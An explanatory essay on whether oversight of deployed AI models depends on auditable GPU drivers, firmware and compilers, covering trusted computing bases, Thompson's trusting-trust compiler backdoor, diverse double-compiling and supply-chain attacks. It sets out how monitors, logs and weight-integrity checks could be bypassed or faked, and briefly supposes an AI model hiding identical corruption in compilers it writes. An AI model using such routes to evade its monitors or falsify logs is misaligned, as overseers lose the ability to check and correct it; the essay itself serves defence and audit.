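# Does trustworthy AI oversight require auditable drivers, firmware and compilers?

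## What an oversight claim depends on

AI oversight means checking what a deployed AI system does and stepping in when it goes wrong. Developers' safety teams, outside auditors, customers and government agencies all do this work, but few of them can watch the machine itself. They rely on what its operator tells them, which is mostly three kinds of claim.

A monitoring claim is a claim that a monitor, a program or person that can raise an alarm, sees all of a model's inputs and outputs. A logging claim is a claim that the record of those inputs and outputs is complete and unaltered. A weight integrity claim is a claim that the weights in use, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model responds, are exactly the ones evaluators tested and approved.

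Each of these oversight claims is about programs running on a computer, including the low-level software a model depends on. The chip that runs the model (the accelerator, usually a graphics processor or GPU) comes with its own firmware, driver, libraries and compiler, which together make up the accelerator stack. The chip's maker writes most of this software, and outsiders can read only parts of it. Whether that matters for a given claim depends on which parts the claim relies on, and the easiest way to find out is to follow a single prompt through the stack.

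### One prompt and the layers it touches

Suppose an insurance company runs a language model in a data centre, and a customer asks it whether their policy covers a burst pipe. The insurer has told its regulator that a monitor checks every answer, that it keeps logs for five years, and that the model is the version an outside laboratory tested in the spring.

The question reaches a server over an encrypted connection. Serving software decrypts it, splits the text into tokens (fragments of words, each with a number) and groups it with other customers' questions so the chip can process many at once. In a simple set-up, the same software also sends a copy of the text to the monitor and writes it to the log.

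The tokens then go to the accelerator. Engineers generated most of the instructions it will execute when they prepared the service, using a machine-learning compiler, a program that turns a trained model into instructions for a particular chip. On NVIDIA hardware, the last steps include translating PTX, a virtual instruction set that no chip executes directly, into machine instructions, which a disassembler displays in a notation called SASS. PTX and SASS instructions do not always correspond one to one, so reading the PTX is not enough to know exactly what the chip does. *SFU-Sim* (2026), a study that reproduces some of the chips' arithmetic bit for bit in software, gives an example in which one PTX instruction for an approximate sine becomes a multiplication that rescales the input, followed by the hardware's sine operation.

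The model calls libraries from the chip's maker for the heavy arithmetic, mostly multiplying large matrices. These libraries run on top of the driver, the software through which the operating system controls a device. NVIDIA's driver has a user-mode part, which runs inside the program that uses the GPU, and a kernel-mode part, which runs in the core of the operating system with broad control over the whole machine. The driver moves the weights into the GPU's memory when the service starts. It later moves the tokens there too and queues the work.

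The GPU has small processors of its own that run firmware. The most important for everyday operation is the GPU System Processor, or GSP. According to *GSP Firmware*, a chapter of NVIDIA's driver manual, the GSP takes over initialization and management tasks that the driver traditionally performed on the server's main processor. NVIDIA describes its driver as "split between a host CPU portion" and a GSP portion, in a message quoted in Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*. Gu, Valdez and colleagues intercepted the traffic between the two portions and decoded 1,588 types of command for *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 security study from IBM Research and Ohio State University.

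Finally, the chip uses the tokens and the weights to compute a probability for every possible next token. The serving software picks a token, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. The text goes to the monitor, the log and the customer.

Two more layers never handle the prompt, so a map of the prompt's path would leave them out. Host firmware starts the server before the operating system loads, and some of it keeps running underneath. The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small separate computer on the server's board that administrators use to restart or repair the machine remotely, even when its operating system is off. Gu and colleagues include both the host's boot firmware and the BMC among the things an attacker might control, with the BMC giving another route to the GPU's configuration. Their attacker may also try to install altered firmware on the GPU.

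### The trusted computing base

Security engineers call the set of parts that a guarantee depends on its trusted computing base. *Trusted computing base (TCB)*, an entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as all the hardware, firmware and software protection mechanisms in a system that together enforce a security policy. *Design Patterns for Building Secure Systems*, David Wagner's lecture notes at Berkeley, defines a trusted component as one that can violate the security goals if it misbehaves. A component is therefore trusted if the guarantee depends on it, whether or not it is trustworthy.

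For an oversight claim, the trusted computing base is every part whose failure could make the claim false without anyone noticing. This excludes many parts, such as the power supply, because if it fails, the customer gets no answer and the insurer hears about it within minutes. It includes the baseboard management controller (BMC), because if the BMC gives someone a way to delete a log entry, the service keeps running as before and the deletion can go unnoticed.

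*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) is the classic account of what such a base should look like. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it commissioned a panel to plan the research. The panel's report proposed a "reference monitor", a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The report set three requirements for this mechanism.

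- The mechanism must be tamper-proof. If someone can alter it, its checks mean nothing.
- The system must always invoke it. If some programs run without the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other two demands themselves.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases, and nobody has grounds to certify the system.

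Anderson assessed a commercial system of the day, Honeywell's GCOS III, against these demands. Its hardware resembled a reference monitor in that it confined each user's program to its own region of memory. But a program had to call the operating system to read or write a file, and most of the operating system ran with the confinement switched off, so the system did not always invoke the check. If the operating system itself is counted as the checking mechanism, then the mechanism was 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, too big to analyse. The system was not tamper-proof either, since teams hired to break in had repeatedly succeeded.

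The same exercise works for the insurer's monitor. Can an answer reach the customer by a path that skips the monitor, such as a debugging interface or a hastily configured backup server? Who can change the monitor's code or its alarm threshold? A modern server does worst on size. The GSP firmware that Phoronix described, which is one of eight layers, came to 62 megabytes. That figure covers several files and includes data as well as code, so it doesn't give an instruction count, but the firmware is still too large to analyze completely.

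Anderson's mechanism looks up an entry in a list, whereas an AI monitor is often a neural network that estimates whether a text is harmful, and no one can test a neural network completely. The three demands can still apply to the code that brings every text to the monitor and acts on its estimate. Even if that code meets all three, the accuracy of the estimates has to be judged by measured error rates.

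Anderson also noted that the principles assume that the system identifies its users reliably, that guards and locks protect the equipment, and that the hardware works correctly. The panel thought hardware faults had little effect on security apart from isolated incidents. Setting them aside was reasonable when the question was who could read which file. But a weight integrity claim is partly about what is in the hardware's memory, so assuming that the hardware works correctly assumes part of what is in dispute.

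### Hashes and signatures

Much of the later argument uses two cryptographic tools. The first, a hash function H, turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length, which is 384 bits for the common function SHA-384. Changing a single bit of the file gives an unrelated value, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same value. If the laboratory computed H(w) for the weights w it tested in the spring, anyone can hash the file in use today and compare the two values.

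Hashes also protect logs. Each entry eᵢ carries the value hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ), where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining the two inputs. Editing entry k later changes hₖ and every value after it, so a regulator who holds a copy of the latest value can detect the edit. The regulator cannot use the chain to detect an event that the software never logged.

A digital signature ties a file to whoever holds a secret key. The holder uses that key to compute the signature from the file's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. GPUs rely on signatures when they start. According to the Linux kernel documentation for Nova, an open-source driver for NVIDIA chips, the driver gives the GPU's security processor the location of a firmware image, along with a SHA-384 hash, a public key and a signature, which the processor verifies. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled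 Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains that a device with this kind of secure boot runs only firmware that its manufacturer has signed. Some devices also refuse firmware whose version number is below a stored minimum, which stops an attacker from reinstalling a validly signed release with known flaws.

A valid signature shows who approved the firmware, but not what the firmware does. Requiring signatures also hinders auditors, because an outsider who obtained the source and compiled it could not run the result without the maker's key.

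A hash reported by the insurer also doesn't prove which weights are in use. When the regulator asks for the hash, a program on the insurer's server computes it, and that program could be written to return the expected value regardless of the weights. Even a program that computes the hash correctly reads the file on disk, not the copy in the GPU's memory. Attestation, a signed report from the hardware stating which code it loaded, is meant to address the first of these problems.

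### Three claims with three different bases

If the monitor, the log and the model all share one server, they have nearly the same trusted computing base. The kernel-mode driver can access memory across the machine, so a flaw in it can affect the monitor's data and the log as easily as the model's weights. An operator can reduce this overlap by moving components to separate machines. For example, the insurer could put the monitor and the logging software on a second computer, a gateway that decrypts all traffic, and arrange the network so that the GPU server can reach the outside world only through it.

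| Part | Monitoring claim | Logging claim | Weight integrity claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving software, compiler, libraries, driver, GPU firmware and chip of the GPU server | No | No | Yes |
| Host firmware and BMC of the GPU server | Only if they open a second way out | Only if they open a second way out | Yes |
| Gateway: software, operating system, firmware, BMC | Yes | Yes | No |
| Accelerator stack that runs the monitor, if the monitor is a model | Yes | No | No |
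| Log storage and its administrators | No | Yes, for five years | No |

In this arrangement, a corrupted driver on the GPU server can make the model give the customer a false answer about burst pipes. The driver cannot hide the answer from the monitor, which reads the same text as the customer. The log records the false answer accurately, which is all the logging claim requires. Only the weight integrity claim fails, or at least fails to serve its purpose.

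A claim of weight integrity can be literally true even if a faulty compiler makes the service compute something different from the tested model. But the regulator cares about the weights because the laboratory's test results are supposed to carry over to the running service. A claim that leaves out the compiler would be of little use for that purpose, so the compiler belongs in the trusted computing base.

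The "No" entries in the top row hold only if the monitor reads finished text. Some monitors instead read the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers inside the neural network. These exist only on the accelerator, so the base must again include the whole accelerator stack. The same is true if the model acts as an agent and runs commands on the GPU server itself, because those actions never cross the gateway. The entries also require that no network traffic bypass the gateway. A BMC usually has its own network port, and leaving that port unfiltered would break Anderson's rule that the check must always be invoked.

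### Accidents, intruders, insiders and makers

How much of a base needs inspection also depends on what might go wrong with it. The Air Force's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) distinguished between accidents, attacks by outsiders and attacks by legitimate users. Commercial systems of the time gave limited protection against accidents and almost none against deliberate attempts to break their controls. The usual defence against outsiders was a barrier around the system and everyone who used it, which did nothing to stop a malicious user with legitimate access.

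Accidental faults can occur in any layer. A bug in a library is as likely to spoil a harmless answer as a dangerous one, and ordinary testing has a fair chance of finding it. An outside attacker chooses a target, and will naturally start with whatever faces a network, which means the serving software and sometimes the BMC. An insider such as a system administrator can often reach the log storage, weight files and host firmware without breaking into anything. For a regulator, the insider may be the whole company, because the operator who makes the oversight claim also owns the machine the claim is about.

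The threat could also come from the maker of the stack, or from a state that can compel or infiltrate the maker. The 1972 panel worried a good deal about this. Anderson noted that even if cleared staff wrote every line of an application, nobody could be sure that the software underneath contained no "trap door", a hidden way past the controls. The first volume traced the problem to maintenance. Nearly all manufacturers maintained their own software, which left customers no way to certify that it was free of trap doors. The panel also wanted the compiler certified or its output independently checked.

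Firmware signatures give no protection in this case, because the maker holds the key. An oversight claim then depends on confidence in the maker's conduct. NCC Group's *Security Risks of AI Hardware for Personal and Edge Computing Devices* (2024), a study commissioned by Google, found that closed designs leave customers over-reliant on the vendor's security practices and make third-party assurance harder. The study covered laptops and other personal devices, but customers depend on the vendor in much the same way in a data centre. Vendors promise little. NVIDIA's *EULA* (2026), the licence for its CUDA programming toolkit, states that the company has not tested or certified the toolkit for systems whose failure could threaten life or cause catastrophic damage, and caps its total liability at ten dollars. Such clauses are ordinary in software licences, but they mean that an oversight claim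 cannot rely on the maker's warranty for assurance.

For rival states, the main difficulty is trusting the maker. Petrie and Aarne point out that a cloud provider could act as a trusted intermediary for a domestic regulator, but an international agreement may have no party that all sides would trust with such deep access. They propose doing the checking in a separate, open-source component that every side can audit, with the proprietary accelerator outside it.

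### Five meanings of "auditable"

A part is auditable if someone other than its maker can inspect it. In practice the word covers at least five situations.

The weakest common assurance is that the maker publishes source code. Anyone can read the code, but reading it does not establish that the binary on the server was built from it. NVIDIA's kernel modules, the kernel-mode part of its Linux driver, are an example. In its notes for version 530, an older release, NVIDIA explained that the published code shares a code base with its proprietary drivers, and that "various processing is performed on the shared code" to produce the public version. The public code is therefore derived from the code NVIDIA's engineers work on, though there is nothing sinister in that.

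Outsiders can confirm that a shipped binary matches its source if they can rebuild it bit for bit. An easier alternative is to build the source themselves and use the result instead of the shipped binary. NVIDIA allows this for its kernel modules. Its installer includes compiled copies for convenience, and the manual explains how to build them instead. A self-built module still needs GPU firmware and user-mode components from the matching release, so the layers below and above it remain closed.

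Some makers show their source code to selected reviewers under a confidentiality agreement. The public then gets the reviewers' conclusion but cannot repeat their work. How far the public can trust that conclusion depends on who picked the reviewers, how long they had, and whether anyone compared the code they saw with the binary that customers run.

Where no source is available, outsiders can still study the binary if the law and the device allow it. The CUDA licence forbids users to reverse engineer, decompile or disassemble any part of the toolkit. Researchers can still learn a fair amount by observing closed software from outside. Gu and colleagues added tracing code to the open kernel driver, substituted modified libraries for the closed user-mode parts, and observed what passed through. They could assess five of the six routes by which data travels between processor and GPU. They marked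 the sixth, which carries CUDA operations and therefore a model's own computation, as unknown for both secrecy and integrity because the runtime and user-mode driver are closed. A search that finds nothing also proves little. Anderson made this point about the break-in teams of 1972, arguing that if such a team fails, one can conclude only that the security of the system is unknown.

Formal proof is the strongest kind of audit. Mathematicians and engineers write down what a program should do, then prove that the code does it, with a computer checking each step. Anderson asked for something close to this, a proof that the design was secure and a demonstration that the implementation matched it. The developers of seL4, a very small operating-system kernel, later achieved such a proof for a real implementation. The proof was feasible because the kernel was so small. Anderson had also demanded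 smallness in 1972, and GPU firmware is far too large to meet that demand.

### What is open in late 2026

NVIDIA now publishes the source of its kernel modules with every driver release, under the permissive MIT licence and the GPLv2, according to *Kernel Modules*, part of its data-centre guide. NVIDIA supports only these open modules on Blackwell and later chips, and its confidential computing feature, which isolates a workload from the machine's operator, requires them. The user-mode components remain closed and are the same whichever version of the modules the customer installs. *Reverse Engineering the CUDA Software Stack* (Stapleton, 2026) reports that nearly all GPU computing passes through CUDA, whose compiler, driver library and mathematics libraries are proprietary.

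| Part of NVIDIA's stack, December 2026 | Status | What outsiders can do | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel-mode driver | Open source | Read it, build it, run their own build | NVIDIA |
| Attestation tools (nvTrust) | Open source | Read them | Gu and colleagues |
| User-mode driver and CUDA runtime | Binary only | Observe them from outside | Gu and colleagues |
| Compiler, including the step to machine code | Proprietary | Inspect its output | Stapleton |
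| Mathematics libraries | Proprietary | Test their results | Stapleton |
| GPU firmware | Signed binary | Check the signature | Gu and colleagues |
| Control registers of the chip | No public specification | Probe them | Gu and colleagues |

A test by Gu and colleagues illustrates the last row. With confidential computing switched on, they read the whole 16-megabyte window through which a server addresses an H100 GPU's control registers, which took about four million reads. Nearly all returned zero, but 1,042 locations returned nonzero values, and no public document explains what most of those locations are for. The researchers asked NVIDIA to explain.

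Other chip makers keep different parts of their software closed. As of 2025, AMD's kernel driver was part of Linux and most of its ROCm computing software, including the compiler, was open source, but its GPU firmware came as binaries. Google published XLA, a compiler for its TPUs and other chips, but kept the TPU-specific part in a closed library. Huawei promised that year to open most of CANN, the software for its Ascend chips, but to keep the compiler closed and publish only its interfaces. A single release can change which parts are open, so an overseer who relies on a part being open should check the installed version.

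Outsiders are also reverse-engineering closed components faster than before. *Learning Exact NVIDIA SASS Encoders with $\mathbb{F}_2$ Linear Algebra* (2026) recovered the format of NVIDIA's 128-bit machine instructions from compiled programs alone. The method looks for a rule y = Ax + b, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, that computes each bit of an encoded instruction from a fixed combination of bits in its description. For the recent Rubin generation, the learned encoder reproduced all 3,608 programs held back for testing, which contained nearly 12.8 million instructions. On code from two outside software projects, it could handle 81.5 and 85.4 percent of the instructions before further training. The resulting open assembler lets people write machine code without NVIDIA's closed tools, but it cannot be used to determine why NVIDIA's compiler chose the instructions it did.

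In December 2026 a developer released a complete replacement for NVIDIA's kernel-mode driver. HardverFokusz.hu's *Nvdriver* (2026) reported that the developer used the AI model Claude to help reverse engineer the calls that NVIDIA's driver makes, and measured speeds between 95 and 123 percent of the official driver's. Ferreira (2026), in *New open-source Linux Nvidia GPU driver unlocks hidden performance and features*, described functions that the new driver makes available, including direct transfers between GPUs. A driver evidently controls much of what the hardware can do, including which routes data may take. However, the new driver still needs NVIDIA's closed user-mode libraries, and for current chips it replaces the layer that NVIDIA had already opened.

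## Trusting-trust attacks and diverse double-compiling

An outsider who doubts a shipped program can sometimes build it from published source, as NVIDIA allows for its kernel modules. This removes the maker's build machines from the trusted computing base but adds the outsider's own compiler, which is usually a binary somebody else built. In his Turing Award lecture, given in October 1983 and published in 1984, Unix co-creator Ken Thompson explained what a corrupted compiler could do.

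### Thompson's argument

Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, made the argument in three stages. He began with programs that print an exact copy of their own source code. These matter here because they can carry any amount of extra text and copy that too.

The second stage concerns compilers written in the language they compile. C programmers write certain invisible characters with a backslash, such as \n for a new line. Suppose a compiler's developers want to add \v for the vertical tab, which is character number 11. They can't define it by writing \v in the compiler's source, because the current compiler would reject the symbol. So they write the number 11, build the compiler and install the result. They can then replace the 11 with \v, since the installed compiler accepts it. The number 11 no longer appears in the source, but every new compiler still gets it from the binary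 that compiled it.

Thompson then combined the two ideas. He changed the C compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a second password that worked for any user. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have spotted this, so he made another change. Whenever the compiler compiled its own source, it inserted both changes into the new compiler, using the copying technique from the first stage. After building and installing this version once, he could restore the original source, and every later compiler built from that source would still contain both changes.

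This is the trusting-trust attack. Reading the source code of the login program or the compiler doesn't reveal it. Recompiling them doesn't help, because the corrupted compiler puts the changes back. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from untrusted code. He said he could have used an assembler, a loader or a processor's microcode instead of a compiler, and that corruption at those lower levels is harder to find.

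Thompson credited the idea to an Air Force critique of the Multics operating system that he could no longer identify. It was a 1974 review by Paul Karger and Roger Schell. They noted that Multics had a PL/I compiler written in PL/I, so a trap door in the compiler "can maintain itself, even when the compiler is recompiled" (quoted in Wheeler, 2009, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*). The Air Force panel under Anderson had asked for certified compilers two years earlier, and the review gave a concrete reason to require them.

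Thompson also built the attack and tried it on colleagues. In 2023 the programmer Russ Cox asked him for the code, and Thompson said nobody had ever asked before. *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (Cox, 2023) describes the code, which consists of 99 lines of C and a 20-line script. The file dates show that Thompson had finished it by June 1975. He arranged for another group at Bell Labs to copy the corrupted compiler. Because of a bug in his code, the compiler grew slightly each time it compiled itself, and the group noticed. They experimented until the attack could no longer copy itself and they had a clean compiler again, apparently without learning what they had removed.

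The code is short, so writing it is a small obstacle for an attacker. The main difficulty is getting access to a compiler binary that many people will use.

### Checks that a corrupted compiler passes

Inspecting the compiler's machine code is possible in principle, but modern compilers are too large and change too often for this to be practical. The inspection tools may also be compromised. Wheeler notes that Thompson's demonstration also altered the disassembler to hide the added code. Another idea is to build the compiler's source with a second compiler and compare the two binaries. But two uncompromised compilers normally produce different machine code from the same source, and no general procedure can decide whether two different programs behave identically.

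Many compiler developers rely on a bootstrap test. They use the compiler to build itself, use the result to build it again, and check that the last two binaries are identical. This catches many accidental errors, but a corrupted compiler can pass because it copies the corruption into each new binary. When Cox ran Thompson's code in a simulator, the corrupted compiler soon began reproducing itself exactly. Its binary was 12,918 bytes, compared with 10,724 for the clean compiler.

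*TinyMonOS* (Monperrus, 2026) describes a small operating system for which the AI model Claude wrote every line, including the assembler, compiler and linker. GCC, the standard free C compiler, built the first version of these tools. That version built a second, and the second built a third, identical to the second in every byte. Monperrus concludes from this that the final binaries no longer depend on GCC's code generator, but acknowledges Thompson's point that later generations of a toolchain inherit from the first. The conclusion holds if GCC was not compromised, which the matching bytes do not show. A compromise is very unlikely, since a Thompson-style attack has to recognise its target and this compiler did not exist until July 2026. Starting the chain again with a compiler unrelated to GCC and comparing the results would give better evidence than the matching bytes.

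### How diverse double-compiling works

Comparing results in this way is the core of diverse double-compiling. Henry Spencer suggested the idea in a short posting in 1998, and Wheeler worked it out, proved it and tested it. The method needs four inputs:

- c_A, the compiler binary under test
- s_A, the source code from which someone supposedly built it
- s_P, the source code of its parent, meaning the compiler that supposedly did the building (often an earlier version of s_A, or s_A itself)
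- c_T, a second compiler that can compile s_P

Write c(s, b) for the result of compiling source s with compiler binary b. The tester then proceeds as follows.

1. Repeat the original build and check that it gives c_A again. This step is optional, but Wheeler strongly recommends it, because he found that organisations often fail to record everything they need to repeat a build.
2. Compile the parent's source with the second compiler, giving c₁ = c(s_P, c_T).
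3. Run c₁ on the source of the compiler under test, giving c₂ = c(s_A, c₁).
4. Compare c₂ with c_A, bit for bit.

The original parent and c₁ contain different machine instructions because different compilers built them. But both come from s_P, so they should produce the same output from the same input. In diverse double-compiling, that output is another compiler. Wheeler compares this to a program that prints the sum of 2 and 2. Two C compilers will turn it into different binaries, but both binaries will print 4.

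This example uses made-up four-digit hashes. Compiler A is its own parent, so a single file s is the source code for both the compiler and its parent. T is the second compiler.

| Step | A is clean, T is clean | A is corrupted, T is clean | A and T have the same corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of A as shipped | 7f3a | 91c4 | 91c4 |
| A compiles s | 7f3a | 91c4 | 91c4 |
| Stage 1: T compiles s | b210 | b210 | d05e |
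| Stage 2: the stage 1 binary compiles s | 7f3a | 7f3a | 91c4 |
| Does stage 2 match A? | Yes | No | Yes |

The corrupted compiler passes the self-rebuilding check in the second row. It fails the final comparison because it took no part in either stage and so could not insert its changes. The last column shows that the method can give a false all-clear, but only if T contains a corruption that targets this source file and leads to exactly the same bytes. If T changed the compilation of s in some other way, the results would normally differ and the tester would investigate.

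### What a match proves

If the second compiler translates s_P correctly, and the compiler described by s_P translates s_A correctly, then c₂ is a faithful translation of s_A. If c_A is byte-for-byte identical to c₂, then c_A is also a faithful translation of s_A. Wheeler wrote this argument in formal logic, used a theorem-proving program to find the proof, and checked the proof with a separate tool.

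He also proved that an honest compiler will pass under further assumptions, including that the parent is deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output. A mismatch is weaker evidence than a match, since a timestamp in the file or an ordinary bug in either compiler could cause it.

"Trusted" has a fairly narrow meaning in this method. T may be slow, generate code for a different kind of processor, or even contain malicious code, as long as that code doesn't affect the test. Wheeler (2013) pointed out in *Diverse Double-Compiling (DDC) counters "trusting trust"* that T has to compile only one program correctly, so a tester could write a compiler specially for the test. The tester also needs trustworthy copies of the source, a trustworthy program for the comparison, and a computer and operating system that don't interfere.

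A match does not show that the source is harmless, so someone still has to read s_A and s_P, or the one file if they are the same. *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, updated in 2026, gives the example of a Microsoft compiler that in 2016 quietly added telemetry calls to people's programs by default. Double-compiling would not typically detect such behaviour, because it only checks whether a binary matches its source.

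One objection to diverse double-compiling is that the two compilers might share faults. In a 1980s experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programmers separately implemented the same specification, and their programs tended to fail on the same inputs. Wheeler replies that the experiment used a million different inputs, whereas double-compiling uses one pair of source files, on which mature compilers have usually been well tested. A self-copying corruption is also far too elaborate to appear twice by accident. An attacker could still corrupt both compilers deliberately, but would have to guess which second compiler the tester will use, and the tester can choose it years after the attack, or write one and keep it secret.

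Wheeler applied the method to four compilers. With tcc, a small C compiler, he got a result after running into a defect in the conversion of 8-bit values and a problem with certain floating-point constants. A small Lisp compiler passed the comparison without such problems, and a deliberately corrupted version of it failed. The method also worked on the fourth, GCC, an industrial compiler, but only after many failed attempts that he and a colleague had expected to succeed. In a 2018 thesis, Skrimstad built a self-copying attack on the compiler for Go, Google's programming language, and used double-compiling to detect it.

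### Corruption outside the compiler

Trusting-trust attacks can use build tools other than compilers. Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, carried one out through strip, a utility that removes unneeded information from finished binaries. They put one tampered copy into the starting files of NixOS, a version of Linux, and rebuilt the system from unmodified source. The corruption passed to each new copy of strip and from there to nearly everything else. Of the 3,791 programs they could run from a command line, 3,790 displayed the harmless message that stood in for an attack. The exception was Firefox, whose build skips strip. Every package built successfully, and none of the system's functional tests failed.

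Malka and colleagues argue that double-compiling misses this attack because it replaces the compiler but runs the same tampered strip utility on both results. Wheeler's proof still holds because it already requires a trustworthy test environment, but a tester who changes only the compiler hasn't met that condition. The second build should also use different utilities, preferably on a different operating system.

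### Reproducible builds and small seeds

Double-compiling requires reproducible builds, which give the same binary, bit for bit, whoever runs them. Many ordinary builds don't, because they store the time, the folder name or the user's name in the output. Several projects have removed such differences. The makers of Tails, a privacy-focused operating system, publish instructions for reproducing its full image, and the Yocto project, which produces Linux systems for embedded devices, tests every build for reproducibility. According to Wheeler, Debian's developers aim to make every package reproducible and have made a lot of progress. Cox reported that Go's developers had published tools for rebuilding and checking Go's own compilers. He also observed that almost nobody checks whether the binaries they download match the source.

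Reproducible builds alone do not defend against Thompson's attack. *Building a Secure Software Supply Chain with GNU Guix* (2022) points out that if a corrupted compiler runs in a reproducible build, the build "just reproducibly builds a malicious binary". Everyone who starts from the same corrupted compiler gets the same malicious binary, so their matching results are falsely reassuring.

A complementary approach is to shrink the set of binaries that a build starts from, known as its seed. The NixOS seed that Malka and colleagues studied contains about twenty ready-made programs, including a C compiler. Guix, another Linux system, once started from about 250 megabytes of binaries, which nobody could realistically audit. Malka and colleagues report that its developers have since cut the seed to a few hundred bytes. A person can check a program that small byte by byte. The seed builds a slightly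 more capable tool from readable source, that tool builds the next, and the chain eventually reaches GCC and the rest of the system. Other developers have built a similar chain for the programming language OCaml.

The two approaches can support each other. Developers built GNU Mes, a small C compiler in the Guix chain, on three Linux systems with three major versions of GCC, and later with tcc, and always got the same bytes. Wheeler welcomed this as the first public use of double-compiling on a binary apart from his own work. He cautioned that it adds only limited confidence, because the three systems share many components and the first tests all used GCC.

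A tiny seed still runs on an operating system and a processor. Some developers have begun to address the operating system with a minimal kernel that people can build from the same kind of hand-checkable code, but this doesn't address the processor.

### How real attacks compare

Several attackers have reached software through its build process, mostly by simpler means than Thompson's.

In 2015, attackers persuaded iPhone developers to use a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's programming software. The security company FireEye estimated that the attack, known as XcodeGhost, added malicious code to more than 4,000 apps. As in Thompson's case, a corrupt tool compiled clean source code. But the malicious code did not need to survive a rebuild of Xcode from clean source, because the developers installed Xcode ready-made instead of compiling it themselves. Installing the genuine version and rebuilding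 the app would have removed the malicious code.

The attackers who compromised SolarWinds, a maker of network management software, installed a program on its build system that swapped in an altered source file when the compiler started. They did not modify the compiler itself. Malka and colleagues note that the shipped product therefore no longer matched the company's source repository. An independent rebuild on a clean machine would have produced a different binary and exposed the change.

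The backdoor in xz, a widely used compression tool, was discovered in 2024. Its author hid the malicious code among the program's test files and used the release's build scripts to activate it. Rebuilding from the same release files would have reproduced the backdoor, and double-compiling would have revealed nothing wrong with the compiler. Defending against this kind of attack requires reviewing scripts and test files as carefully as the program's main code.

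Corruption that survives recompilation is much rarer. Wheeler relays one anecdote from a programmer, Mike Stute, about a former student who had altered the compiler on a university computer. Rebuilding the compiler from source did not remove the changes, and the compiler also added a secret password to the login program. The story exactly matches Thompson's attack, but it rests on one person's recollection.

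Cox concludes that nobody needs Thompson's method while so many easier ones work. That seems right for most intruders and insiders. A state agency with years to prepare might still choose Thompson's method, especially if it expects its target to audit source code and rebuild everything.

### AI-written compilers as the second compiler

Writing an independent compiler used to take an expert months or years, which made Wheeler's suggestion that testers write their own less practical. AI has made it much cheaper. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) describes a C compiler that sixteen copies of Anthropic's Claude wrote in two weeks for just under $20,000. It has 100,000 lines of code and can build a working Linux kernel for three kinds of processor. The compiler is an obvious candidate for use in a double-compiling test, but as of December 2026 nobody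 appears to have published such a test or a proposal for one.

The new compiler is only partly independent of existing ones. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026), who founded LLVM, judged that GCC and LLVM, the other main free compiler project, were clearly part of Claude's training data, and that Claude had in effect translated large parts of them into another programming language. But a Thompson-style corruption is in a compiler's binary and no longer in its source, so a model that learned from the source would not have learned the corruption. The new compiler could still inherit design ideas and ordinary mistakes.

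The compiler's practical dependence on GCC is more serious. When Carlini published the work, the compiler's own assembler and linker were still unreliable, and the demonstration used GCC's. If either of those were corrupted, it would affect both sides of the comparison, as strip did in NixOS. The AI-written compiler is a Rust program, so the Rust compiler that builds it also becomes part of the trusted computing base. The assembler and linker that Claude wrote for TinyMonOS avoid the dependence on GCC's, but they work with a compiler for a reduced form of C that could not handle most real software.

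Accuracy is another concern. Regehr (2026), a compiler researcher, cited tests in which Anthropic's compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 randomly generated programs from one source and 5 of 101 from another. Jones found in *An LLM generated C compiler* that the compiler did well on correct C code in a few small tests. For double-compiling, it has to translate only one program correctly, and a mistake would usually cause a false alarm rather than a false match. A more serious limit is that Anthropic's compiler accepts only C, while building GCC has required a C++ compiler since 2013. It might work for tcc or an old version of GCC, which a tester could then use to build newer ones.

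One advantage of AI-written compilers is that a corruption planted years ago could not have targeted a compiler generated last week. A tester could generate several with different companies' models and keep them private. Using different models matters if AI also helped write the compiler under test, because a single model might put the same hidden corruption in both compilers.

### Applying the method to accelerators

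Parts of the accelerator stack pose no special difficulty. Ordinary C compilers can build NVIDIA's open kernel modules, so an overseer can check the compiler with the methods above and then use it to build the modules.

Double-compiling can also test the compiler that produces instructions for the GPU, even if no second compiler exists for the same chip. A GPU compiler runs on the server's main processor and is itself built by an ordinary compiler, called its parent. If the GPU compiler's source is in C++, for example, the tester needs a second C++ compiler, which is easy to find. The parent builds the GPU compiler, and the tester checks whether the result matches the shipped binary.

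Outsiders cannot do this for NVIDIA's compiler because they don't have its source code, s_A. The source need not be published, however, because a third party could run the test under a private arrangement with the supplier and report the result, as Wheeler notes. AMD publishes most of its compiler software, so outsiders could try the method there without asking AMD. For Google's TPUs, they could test only the published part of XLA.

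Even so, Thompson's attack is probably not the main danger for a GPU compiler. A compiler that only generates GPU code doesn't compile itself, so any malicious change to its binary would disappear the next time the maker rebuilt it from clean source with clean tools. An attacker would have to corrupt the C++ compiler or another build tool to make the change last. A maker that wanted to alter its own closed compiler could put the change in the source, where no outsider would see it.

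GPU firmware has the same problem of missing source. If a maker released the source with a reproducible build, the firmware signature would no longer obstruct an auditor. The auditor's build would be identical to the shipped image, so the maker's existing signature would be valid for both.

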